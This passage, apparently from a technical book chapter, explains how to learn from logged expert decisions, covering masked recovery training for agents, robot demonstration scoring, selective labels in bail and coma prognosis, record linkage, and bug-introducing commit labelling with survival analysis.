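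*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with simpler errors, such as an online service that takes too long to respond. One model recovered from 23.8% of tool failures before any extra training and 32.8% after training on successful trajectories. A second model fell from 37.7% to 33.5%. Yet the same training greatly increased both models' overall task success, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed their weakness in recovering from failures.

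After recovery training, the first model recovered from 61.4% of failures without looking up advice, and from 89.7% when it could consult a collection of more than 55 example failures. The higher figure therefore overstates what training achieved. The researchers inserted the failures deliberately, and another language model simulated the tools and graded the results, so recovery could be harder with real tools.

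### Keeping a mistake in view without copying it

Records of recoveries also contain the mistakes that came before them, which is a problem for ordinary cloning. For example, a customer-service agent might look up an account by email address, get an error, ask for the customer's name and postal code, then try again and find the account. Cloning every action would teach a model to recover, but also to make the failed lookup as often as the agent did. If the failed lookup were cut, the model's training example would no longer show why the agent asked for the name and postal code.

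*Masking* solves this by keeping the failed action in the model's input but leaving it out of the loss:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} m_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent could see before action $a_t$. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for the failed lookup and 1 for the actions worth copying. The failed lookup and its error message remain in $h_t$ for every later step, so the model learns what to do after seeing them.

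*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen et al., 2026) uses this approach for agents that call software tools. Its mask also excludes actions that the agent couldn't have justified from what it could see, such as using an order number available only to the program that generated the example. This also addresses the hidden-information problem.

Useful recoveries were rare in the team's collection. Of the 34,772 candidate trajectories that had passed its checks, only 10.0% contained an approved decision after a genuine error. To collect more, the team created tasks in which a tool would reject a call for a reason the agent could discover. The complete method raised average scores by 16.9 to 29.8 percentage points across five model sizes, though these gains also reflect the new tasks and other changes in how the team chose its data.

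Masking requires knowing which action was wrong. When a tool rejects a call, the rejection immediately provides that label. But if an agent reads the wrong year's sales figures, no error message appears, and every calculation based on those figures still runs. Hu, Li and colleagues could locate such errors because they built their tasks with a correct value for every step, which ordinary office work doesn't have.

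Masking a failed lookup means the model isn't trained to copy it, but a model that already tends to make that mistake may continue to do so. Discouraging the mistake takes either examples of a better first action or a training method that penalizes failures.

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined masking with such a method for agents that use a computer's command line. After a small model failed a task, the researchers saved the computer's state and had a stronger model continue from there. They trained the small model with its failed history as input and calculated the loss only on the stronger model's recovery. The small model then practiced recovering from its own new failures through reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. Its success rate on a standard test of command-line work rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, but that gain includes the effect of the reinforcement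 learning.

Xie and colleagues added the practice because a model's mistakes change as it improves, so recoveries from its earlier mistakes may not help much with its later ones. The *CUA-Recovery* results provide some evidence for this concern. In them, the trained model took over failed attempts by a different agent, Kimi-K3. Starting right after the error, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. Starting 20 steps later, it completed 15.2%, compared with 23.1% for Kimi-K3.

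### The case for leaving failures out

Showing a model failed actions also carries a risk. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so a model that sees a failed call in its history could make the same call again, much as the driving clone waits at a green light because it was waiting a moment ago. Even strong models can do this. Xie and colleagues had to screen the stronger model's recoveries for loops in which it repeated an unsuccessful command without changing anything, because training on those loops would have taught the small model to do the same.

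Clean successes are also easier to collect and harder to misuse. To collect one, a developer only has to check the final result, whereas a recovery example requires a saved failure, a correct diagnosis and a continuation that works. Successes may be enough for short tasks in which mistakes are obvious and easy to undo. The case for including recoveries is strongest in long tasks, where an agent is likely to make some mistake and its effects build up.

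A developer could find out which applies by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of data, as Hu, Li and colleagues did, and then testing both on new tasks and on unfinished tasks that already contain an error. The test should also include some unfinished tasks without errors, to show whether either copy reports errors that aren't there.

### Scoring robot demonstrations

A success filter may remove nothing from a robot's training data, because the operators have usually repeated each demonstration until it worked. Some of these successes are still bad examples for a robot. Suppose an operator sometimes lifts a cup by its thin handle and sometimes by its body. Both ways work, so all the demonstrations are labeled successes. A robot trained to copy the operator, but whose gripper is often a few millimeters off, might succeed 40% of the time with the handle and 90% with the body.

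In 2025 Annie Chen and colleagues introduced a method called Demo-SCORE that uses the robot's own results to choose among demonstrations:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot try the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.
4. Use the classifier to score the original demonstrations, discard those that look like failures, and train again.

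In simulation and on real robots, the new policies succeeded about 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all the data. The robot's failures are useful here, even though no policy copies them, because they show which human techniques are hard for the robot to reproduce.

Another method from 2025, CUPID, by Christopher Agia and colleagues, estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's performance. It uses an *influence function*, a formula for how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\ell_i$ be the cloning loss on demonstration $i$, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The influence of the demonstration on expected reward $J$ is approximately proportional to

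$$-\nabla_\theta J^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell_i.$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$, is the gradient of the demonstration's loss with respect to the parameters. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$ gives an estimate of how the demonstration would change the parameters. $\nabla_\theta J$ describes how that change would affect the reward, and CUPID estimates it from the robot's recorded attempts and their outcomes. In one set of simulated tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected with this method, matched the best available results.

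Other scores depend only on how a demonstration looks, such as whether its movements are smooth, its trajectory is short or its actions are easy to predict. In 2025, Joey Hejna and colleagues proposed a more careful version that favors demonstrations covering varied situations with predictable actions. These scores need no robot trials and can identify clumsy or erratic operators. But if every operator lets go of the cup slightly too early, the error is predictable and the demonstrations still score well.

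A score calculated from actions alone can miss even an obvious failure. A robot gripper that closes just beside a cup may follow almost the same path, receive almost the same commands and move just as smoothly as one that closes around it. Detecting the failure requires a camera, a pressure sensor or a person who checks whether the gripper is holding anything.

Scores based on results also have drawbacks. With 50 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so detecting small differences between sets of demonstrations takes many robot trials. A classifier can also give a demonstration a low score because the situation was difficult, even if the technique was good. If the robot usually fails when the cup is at the far end of the table, the classifier may reject the demonstrations that show how to reach it there, leaving the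 next policy with even less data on the hardest cases. Comparing demonstrations only with others that start from a similar position would reduce this risk, provided the log contains enough of them.

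## What if the expert's decision prevents the outcome from being seen?

A developer has to know how each decision turned out to separate successes from failures, but some decisions prevent anyone from finding out. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a doctor who decides against a biopsy doesn't learn what it would have found.

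In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem, with bail as their main example. Waiting doesn't help because the decision prevents the outcome from being seen, rather than delaying it.

### Why more records don't help

To predict whether defendants will return, a court needs $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of outcome $Y$ for a person with recorded features $X$. A model trained on the available outcomes instead estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, where $D=1$ means that a judge chose release (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

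Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who arrive with a relative willing to vouch for them, and 6 of those fail to return to court. Of the 40 kept in jail, 16 would have failed to return if released. The true rate for this kind of file is 22%, but the records show 10%, and they would still show 10% if there were a million such defendants. Lenders have the same problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate they are for all applicants.

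A standard correction gives more weight to underrepresented cases. If judges release one in ten defendants with a certain kind of file, each released defendant counts ten times. This works only if the released defendants resemble the jailed ones in every relevant way that the file omits. Judges must also release some defendants with every kind of file. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released defendants to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both conditions for an exact answer. When the judge knows more than the file contains, it derives only a range.

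When a model takes over the decisions, some outcomes still go unseen. For example, a hospital that tests only the patients its model rates as high-risk gets no test results for the rest. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this problem for a decision-maker who sees outcomes only for people the current model accepts.

### Coma after cardiac arrest

When a person's heart stops, the brain loses oxygen, and many patients whom doctors revive remain in a coma. Doctors and families then have to decide whether to continue life support, such as a ventilator. If they expect no recovery and withdraw it, the patient usually dies soon after, and no one can know whether the patient would have woken up.

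The expert's decision can produce a result that seems to confirm the expert's judgment. When a doctor sees a bad sign, expects the patient to die and withdraws treatment, the patient's death strengthens the doctor's belief in the sign, even though withdrawing treatment caused the death. Doctors who bled their patients also misread the results, but many of those patients recovered.

Many prediction models have counted these deaths as failures to recover. According to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such models largely learn when doctors stopped treatment in the past. Although the log has an outcome label for every patient, the training is close to behavioral cloning, because "died" often means that the doctors withdrew life support.

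A model can then make its own predictions come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient and others like him go without it and die. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

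### The range that the data allow

Suppose 100 patients are in a coma. Doctors stop treatment for 60, who all die, and continue it for the other 40, of whom 10 recover. If $q$ is the proportion of the 60 who would have recovered with continued treatment, the recovery rate for the whole group is

$$0.4 \times 25\% + 0.6 \times q.$$

The records contain no information about $q$, so the answer depends on what we assume:

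| Assumption about the 60 patients | Recovery rate with continued treatment |
|---|---|
| None would have recovered | 10% |
| They would have recovered as often as the other 40 | 25% |
| All would have recovered | 70% |

Studies that count every death as a failure to recover report the first figure, which assumes that the doctors never stopped too early. Studies that leave out the 60 patients report the second, which assumes that the doctors chose those patients without regard to prognosis. Neither assumption is plausible. Without an assumption, the data are consistent with any recovery rate from 10% to 70%, and a larger group with the same proportions would give the same range.

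Real data can be even less informative. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital. 620 patients regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, while 340 were still unresponsive at discharge or died by neurological criteria (brain death). It is uncertain whether the other 1,431 could have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The team counted the 564 as uncertain because doctors may have held back some treatments. The possible recovery rate runs from 26% to 86%, depending on how many of the 1,431 could have recovered. Elmer and colleagues consider this range too wide to be useful.

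### Asking experts what would have happened

To learn more about the uncertain cases, Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 specialists from several countries. Groups of three or four met by video to review a patient's history, brain scans and brain-wave recordings. Each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left the hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven answers that ranged from no chance to more likely than not. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time and produced 4,381 estimates.

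Most estimates were below 1%, but for 913 patients (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or higher. All the experts did so for only 227 patients. At a threshold of 10%, these counts fall to 203 and 18. The 63.8% figure therefore depends on using a low threshold and on counting a patient even if only one expert's estimate reached it. The team chose 1% because medical professionals in an earlier survey had considered it relevant to these decisions.

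The team also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts their outcomes. The experts gave all 30 more than a 25% chance of recovery. That is reassuring, but these files included information up to discharge, which probably made recovery easier to recognize. Nobody can run the same check on the patients who died. The experts knew that those patients had died, and they had learned to judge such cases in a profession where withdrawal regularly hides the outcome.

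### Testing a model on both groups

Shen and colleagues used these estimates to train and test prediction models. Their version of the data had 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had uncertain outcomes. Doctors had observed the outcomes of the other 1,068, of whom 726 recovered and 342 did not. The models used basic information such as age, heart rhythm and depth of coma.

For each uncertain patient $j$, the team converted the experts' answers into probabilities and averaged them to get $\tilde p_j$. It then trained a neural network $f$ to minimize

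$$L = L_{\text{observed}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(f(x_j) - \tilde p_j\right)^2.$$

The first term measures errors on patients with observed outcomes, and the second measures disagreement with the experts about the $n$ uncertain patients used in training. A larger $\lambda$ gives the experts' estimates more weight. The team could also give extra weight to observed patients who had not recovered.

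It evaluated the models separately on the two groups. For observed patients, it calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random one who did not (0.5 is no better than guessing), and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For uncertain patients, it measured the average distance between the models' predictions and the experts' estimates.

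| Neural network | AUROC, observed patients | Brier score, observed patients | Distance from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models rank observed patients almost equally well, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would see no reason to prefer one. But their probabilities differ greatly, and moving closer to the experts on uncertain patients made the predictions for observed patients much worse. A model that gave every patient a 68% chance of recovery, the rate in the observed group, would have a Brier score of about 0.218. Both models that used expert estimates had worse scores. The model that relied more heavily on the estimates agreed with the experts partly by giving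 nearly all uncertain patients a very low chance, including those for whom the experts had some hope.

The first model isn't necessarily 41 points off. Two-thirds of the uncertain patients were in the deepest recorded category of coma, and about 21% of the observed patients in that category recovered. Doctors may have continued treatment for patients who had better scans or other good signs missing from the model's inputs, which would make the model too optimistic about the rest. Or the experts may be too pessimistic. We can't tell which from the data, and Shen and colleagues don't treat agreement with the experts as accuracy. More detailed inputs, such as brain-wave recordings, might reduce the conflict by helping a model distinguish the two groups of patients.

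### Patients whose treatment continued

Another approach is to study patients whose doctors did not withdraw treatment early. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest. All continued to receive life support for at least four weeks unless they died sooner. A year later, 33 (32.7%) had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst, and 43 had died.

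The team tested four warning signs that guidelines recommend:

- missing pupil and corneal reflexes
- a severely abnormal brain-wave recording
- no response in the brain's cortex to stimulation of a nerve in the arm
- a high blood level of an enzyme that damaged nerve cells release

Within two weeks, 16 patients had two or more of these signs, and none of them had a good outcome. The signs were less reliable in the first week, when one of the 15 patients with at least two signs went on to do well, though that patient's signs had all cleared by the second week. This difference matters because many doctors withdraw treatment between the third and tenth day.

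The doctors knew the test results, so pessimism could still have influenced the outcomes. Goetze and colleagues give several reasons to think this isn't the main explanation. Early withdrawal of treatment is the most direct way for a prediction to cause a death, and they had excluded patients who underwent it. They also compared their patients with 39 who had been excluded for this reason. On every sign, those 39 looked at least as badly off as the patients who did poorly with continued treatment, and much worse than those who recovered. Of the 39, 48% lacked the cortical response, compared with 7% of patients with poor outcomes and none of those with good outcomes. Studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal is rare or did not occur, also found no good outcomes among patients with two of the recommended signs.

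The comparison with the 39 patients is weaker than it looks. If doctors withdrew treatment because of these signs, the patients whose treatment stopped would have bad signs whether or not the signs were reliable. Only three patients with continued treatment lacked the cortical response, so the study provides little evidence about this sign, which was common among those whose treatment stopped. The Korean and Italian results are more convincing because they don't depend on this comparison.

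Goetze and colleagues accept that they can't rule out self-fulfilling prediction. They did not systematically record causes of death or later decisions to limit treatment, and doctors may have treated patients with bad signs less intensively. The numbers are also small, so even if 17% of patients with two or more signs could recover, a group of 16 would contain no recoveries about one time in twenty. The signs also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did poorly, so most of the uncertainty remains.

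### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

If experts disagree about when to stop, one expert's records can fill gaps in another's. Suppose the doctor in the example above, who continued treatment for 40 of 100 patients, shares a ward with a colleague. The hospital assigns each patient to whichever doctor is on duty, so both doctors see similar patients. The colleague continues treatment for 70 of 100 patients, and 16 recover.

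The colleague's records are consistent with a recovery rate between 16% and 46%. Because the two groups of patients are alike, the same range applies to both, and it is half as wide as the original range of 10% to 70%. If the colleague continues treatment for everyone the first doctor would have, plus 30 more patients, then 6 of those 30 recovered, and the first doctor is giving up on some patients too soon.

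This requires that the two doctors have similar patients and provide equally good care apart from the decision to stop. If the colleague works at a better hospital, the extra recoveries could be due to better nursing. The figure of one in five also requires that the colleague never stops treating a patient whom the first doctor would keep treating.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the idea to test bail algorithms. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and rejects the 10 it considers riskiest. The remaining 80 were all released, so researchers can count how many failed to return to court and compare that number with the count for the strict judge's 80. But they can only test rules that are at least as strict as the most lenient judge.

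Decisions about life support vary for reasons besides prognosis. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of patients with severe brain injuries, most of them from strokes or accidents. Older patients were more likely to have treatment withdrawn, and most American studies that examined race found that withdrawal was more common for white patients. In 31 of the studies, the decision also depended partly on the doctor or institution. Some of this variation could support comparisons, but comparing hospitals is risky because their patients also differ. It is better to compare doctors who take turns on the same ward.

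### Trusting the cases on which experts agree

Comparing experts is no use if they all make the same decision. For those cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 to treat the agreement itself as the label:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are on record for every case.
2. Find the cases where it predicts that experts would almost never make the decision that reveals the outcome.
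3. Label those cases with the outcome the experts evidently expected.
4. Train the final model on these labels together with the observed outcomes.

The team tested the method on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers decide which calls to investigate, and the records show whether an investigated child went into care within two years. If the chance of an investigation was below 5%, the method labeled the child as low-risk. These labels made little difference to overall accuracy on the real data, because workers rarely dismissed calls with such certainty. The team then altered the data so that many more calls were clear dismissals, all of them correct. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

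In most logs only one expert sees each case, so agreement between experts is hard to measure. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction. They count a confident prediction as agreement if it depends on many experts, but not if it depends on only one or two.

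The assumption would considerably narrow the range for the coma patients. For 518 of the 1,431 uncertain patients, every expert put the chance of recovery below 1%. If we count those 518 as unable to recover, the highest possible recovery rate falls from 86% to 64%. It falls to 34% if we count all 1,228 patients whom every expert gave less than a 10% chance, although some of them could have recovered even if the experts were right.

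The assumption is that experts are right when they agree. This is reasonable when they have had good feedback, but any error they share becomes a label, which makes it permanent. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. Coma is a difficult case because the experts rarely saw what happened to patients like those they had given up on.

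### Finding later events among the untested

A patient who doesn't get a test can still have a heart attack later. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used this fact in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a 2022 study of emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for blocked heart arteries. They trained a model on tested patients to predict who would need treatment, and compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions.

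Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and those tests rarely found anything to treat. An early version of the study, from 2019, used a large national sample and classed slightly more than half of the expensive tests as wasted. The doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Those patients had no test results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them over the next 30 days. Enough of them had heart problems or died that, by standard clinical thresholds, doctors should have tested them.

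A model that copied these doctors would waste tests on some patients and miss heart attacks in others. But the doctors might have had good reasons not to test the high-risk patients, such as frailty that ruled out treatment. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts on which the staff happened to test more or fewer patients, as one might compare lenient and strict judges. The results supported both conclusions, that doctors tested some patients unnecessarily and failed to test others who needed it.

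Later events are an imperfect substitute for a test. Some blockages cause no trouble within 30 days, and some patients die of something else. The method also works only if the outcome can still happen after the decision. Later events can't show whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, or whether a patient who died after doctors withdrew life support would have woken up.

Even so, the check can reveal a serious failure. Suppose 2,000 people come to an emergency room, half with a normal ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and half with an abnormal one. In each half, 50 people have a form of heart disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Another 200 people in the abnormal half have a form that does. Doctors test 90% of the people with abnormal ECGs. They test people with normal ECGs only if something else worries them, so they test 45 of the 50 who are sick and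 45 of the 950 who are not.

| | Sick, of all patients | Sick, of tested patients | Sick, of untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Abnormal ECG | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model trained on the tested patients' ECGs learns that a normal ECG indicates twice the risk of an abnormal one, which is the reverse of the truth for untested patients. The doctors' decisions were sensible and every test result was correct, but the model has no information about what worried the doctors.

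Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in real emergency patients. They trained three models to predict from ECGs which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery after an invasive artery test. The models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients. On untested patients, they predicted major heart problems and deaths within 30 days worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478. The two groups had different outcome measures, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but that difference alone probably would not reverse the ranking.

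The models' performance on untested patients depended heavily on which diagnosis they were trained to predict. Those trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 on these patients. One trained on unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart that can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. A developer who tested the models only on patients with known diagnoses could easily have missed how poorly the angina model did on untested patients.

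## How can old decisions be joined to what happened later?

Many of the outcomes missing from a demonstration log are recorded somewhere else. For example, joining the first hospital's discharge note for the man with chest pain to the second hospital's record of his heart attack gives the discharge an outcome label.

The work has five steps:

1. Choose the outcome and the *window*, which is the period after the decision in which the outcome counts.
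2. Match the records that belong to the same person or the same piece of code.
3. Assign each outcome to one or more earlier decisions.
4. Mark the cases that nobody has observed for the whole window yet.
5. Keep anything learned after the decision out of the model's inputs.

### From two databases to one label

The definition of the outcome can change the result. *A national cohort study of long-term opioid prescription* cites a review in which the proportion of new opioid users who became long-term users ranged from 0.2% to 35.8%. Some of that range comes from differences between patients, and some from how researchers defined and measured long-term use. The result also depends on how long patients are followed. In *Prevalence and Risk Factors Associated With Long-term Opioid Use After Injury*, only a third of the injured workers who counted as long-term users in the first 90 days were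 still taking opioids at 180 days. A team that tries ten definitions and keeps the most striking result will often be reporting a chance finding, so it should write down the outcome and the follow-up period before looking at the results.

Matching records is easy if both databases use the same patient number. If they don't, the team has to estimate the probability that two records belong to the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out the standard method in 1969. For each field, let $m$ be the probability that it agrees when the records belong to the same person, and $u$ the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. A field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by $m/u$, and a field that differs multiplies them by $(1-m)/(1-u)$.

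Suppose the man's record is one of a million at the second hospital. One record there has his surname and date of birth but a different postal code:

| Field | Result | Among true matches | Among strangers | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Agrees | 97% | 1 in 20,000 | 19,400 |
| Surname | Agrees | 90% | 1 in 500 | 450 |
| Postal code | Differs | 20% | 99.9% | 0.2 |

The three numbers multiply to about 1.75 million. The odds started at one in a million, so they are now about 1.75 to 1, which is a probability of 64%. If the postal code had also agreed, the odds would have been about 7,000 to 1. (Multiplying assumes that the fields agree or differ independently, which isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and an address.)

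A missed match usually makes a decision look better than it was. If the team fails to find the man's second record, his discharge looks like a success. People who move or change their names are harder to match, so missed matches are not random.

The team must next choose which decision to link to the outcome. A nurse may have judged the man's case not urgent, a doctor read his heart tracing, and a second doctor discharged him. The team could link the heart attack to the last decision or to all three, but neither rule shows which decision was the mistake. To find out, the team has to compare many patients whose care differed at one of those points.

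The last step is to reconstruct the man's file as it was when the doctor decided. If the first hospital later adds "previous heart attack" to it and engineers use the file as it stands today, a model can "predict" the heart attack from an entry that didn't exist at the time.

Labels also have dates. *KG-Commit* (2026) describes a system that predicts which code changes are faulty. When change $j$ arrives, the system may use labels only up to change $j-g-1$, where the gap $g$ allows time for defects to be found. According to *IRJIT* (2022), earlier research found that ignoring this delay gives false estimates of how well a model performs.

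### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Software projects keep nearly everything needed for this work in one place. The bug fix is the outcome, and the decision is the earlier commit that introduced the bug. In 2005 Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published a way to get from one to the other, now called *SZZ* after their initials:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or replaced.
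3. Use the project's history to find which commit last changed each of those lines.
4. Label those commits as the ones that introduced the bug.

SZZ assumes that the lines a fix removes are the lines that caused the problem, but this is often wrong. A fix may also tidy up unrelated lines, and SZZ then traces the problem to the changes that introduced them. If someone reindented a faulty line, SZZ may trace the problem to the reindenting. And if a programmer forgot to check for an empty value, the fix may only add a check, which leaves SZZ no removed lines to trace.

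Later versions ignore comments, formatting or changes that merely reorganize code, but progress has been slow. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) compared eight versions on fixes to the Linux kernel, whose developers have often recorded since 2013 which commit a fix repairs. They used the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the proportion of commits the method identified that had introduced a bug) and *recall* (the proportion of bug-introducing commits that the method found). The original method scored 0.54, and the best existing successor, from 2025, scored 0.64. The other six scored below the original.

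Risse and Böhme used an agent to find the commit that introduced a bug. The agent first reviews the commits that SZZ suggests. If none of them seems to have introduced the bug, it does a binary search through the history of every file the fix touched, checking at each midpoint whether the bug was already present. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and beat the best earlier F1 score by 9 to 13 points on four datasets. Giving the earlier method the same model barely helped, so the gain came from letting the model search.

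A simpler version did as well or better on all four. It gives the agent every past commit to the affected files, sometimes more than a thousand, and asks which one introduced the bug. The agent searches for a short piece of text taken from the fix. For example, one fix replaced a call to "fsleep", a function the kernel must not use in that context. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. This also works for fixes that delete nothing, because the agent can search for a function named in the fix's description.

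The simple version made 13 errors on 100 recent Linux fixes. In four of them, the bug came from a file that the fix didn't change, so the commit that introduced the bug was not among the candidates. In three others, the developers' label looked doubtful.

All of these methods start from a list of bug fixes, and the usual shortcut for making one is to search commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug". *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (König, Goldenits and colleagues, 2026) compared this shortcut with seven language models that read the message and the code. On 34 Java projects with manually checked issue types, the keyword search found only 39% of the fixes and had an F1 score of 0.40. The best model, of moderate size, scored 0.64, and one five times larger did no better. Precision is probably somewhat higher than measured, because fixes for unreported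 bugs counted as non-fixes.

Testing such a tool only on bug fixes can make it look more accurate than it is. A small model that labeled almost every commit a bug fix scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on three collections that contained only bug fixes, but about 0.4 on the collection that also had ordinary commits.

Errors at the two stages compound. If a team finds 39% of the fixes by keyword and traces 60% of them correctly with the original SZZ, it links 24% of repaired bugs to the right commit. If it finds 72% with the best model under a stricter prompt and traces 81% correctly with the simple agent, it links 59%. Even then, about four in ten faulty commits are not labeled as faulty. These totals are only illustrative, because the rates come from different projects.

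### Commits that look clean because nobody has found the bug

Suppose programmers make 1,000 commits, 100 of which contain a defect, and users find 50 of those defects within six months. A researcher who copies the history at that point labels 50 commits as defective and 950 as clean, although 50 of the 950 also contain a defect. The researcher therefore measures a defect rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%.

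Defect labels are censored in one direction, because later discoveries can change a commit's label from clean to faulty but never the reverse. Researchers usually wait for some time before they label a commit clean. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes an earlier finding that delays in discovering defects ranged from one day to more than 11 years, with medians typically around 90 days or less. Waiting 90 days therefore still leaves many defects undiscovered, while waiting years means training on the kind of code that programmers no longer write.

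Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, measured how labeling code too early affects defect prediction, using 19 open-source projects with more than 4,000 defects. They trained 15 kinds of model twice, once with the labels available at the time and once with labels from much later. With the early labels, every model missed more of the faulty code, while precision hardly changed. A model trained on many faulty files labeled as clean learns to classify similar files as clean.

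Their remedy was to drop files labelled "clean" from the newest release and keep those with a known defect. This raised recall and F1 by about 30%. Dropping one more release sometimes helped further, but dropping more than that left too little recent data and made the models worse. The remedy also makes defects look more common than they are, so a model's predicted probabilities will tend to be too high.

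*Survival analysis* offers a more careful correction, because it uses every case for as long as somebody observed it. Suppose a second batch of 1,000 commits is a year old. Users found 50 defects in its first six months and 25 in the next six. The newer batch has had only six months, with 50 defects found. Simply counting gives 125 defects in 2,000 commits, or 6.3%. The *Kaplan–Meier* estimate instead multiplies the chances of getting through each period without a discovery:

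$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{k \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of commits still under observation with no known defect at the start of period $k$, and $d_k$ is the number of defects found during it. The first period has 100 discoveries among 2,000 commits, and the second has 25 among the 950 that remain in the older batch. The result is $0.95 \times 0.974 = 0.925$, so 7.5% of commits have a defect that users find within a year. That is the right answer for one year, though it still leaves out the defects that take longer.

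The estimate assumes that defects surface as quickly in newer commits as in older ones. That may not be true if the programmers started using an AI agent three months ago.

Training a model takes labels for individual commits, and *weighting* can correct those. If half of all defects surface within six months, each defect found by then can stand for two. More generally, let $p$ be the true proportion of faulty commits and $G(t)$ the proportion of defects found within time $t$. The chance that a commit with no known defect is faulty anyway is

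$$\frac{p\,(1-G(t))}{1 - p\,G(t)}.$$

In the example, this is $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3%. Each of the 50 known faulty commits gets a weight of 2, and each of the 950 apparently clean ones gets a weight of 0.947, which restores the totals of 100 faulty and 900 clean commits.

Giving more weight to the defects that were found makes up for the missing ones only if all defects are equally easy to find. If crashes surface in a week and slow data corruption takes two years, doubling the weight of the crashes teaches a model nothing about corruption. Security flaws are a particularly bad case. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) concludes that the undiscovered flaws in its data are not spread randomly through the code, so a simple correction for label errors probably won't work.

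### Following code until someone changes it

Researchers have begun to use survival analysis to measure how long code from AI agents lasts. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 projects over 13 months until someone changed or removed it. Lines still untouched at the end count as censored.

Xia and Miller also classified the purpose of each change, because people change code for many reasons. Once a programmer rewrites a line to add a feature, no later bug fix can touch the original line, so they used *competing-risks* models, which take this into account. People changed agents' code at about the same overall rate as human code, but corrections to agents' code were 46% more frequent. Projects that merged the most code without review tended to have more trouble with agents' code.

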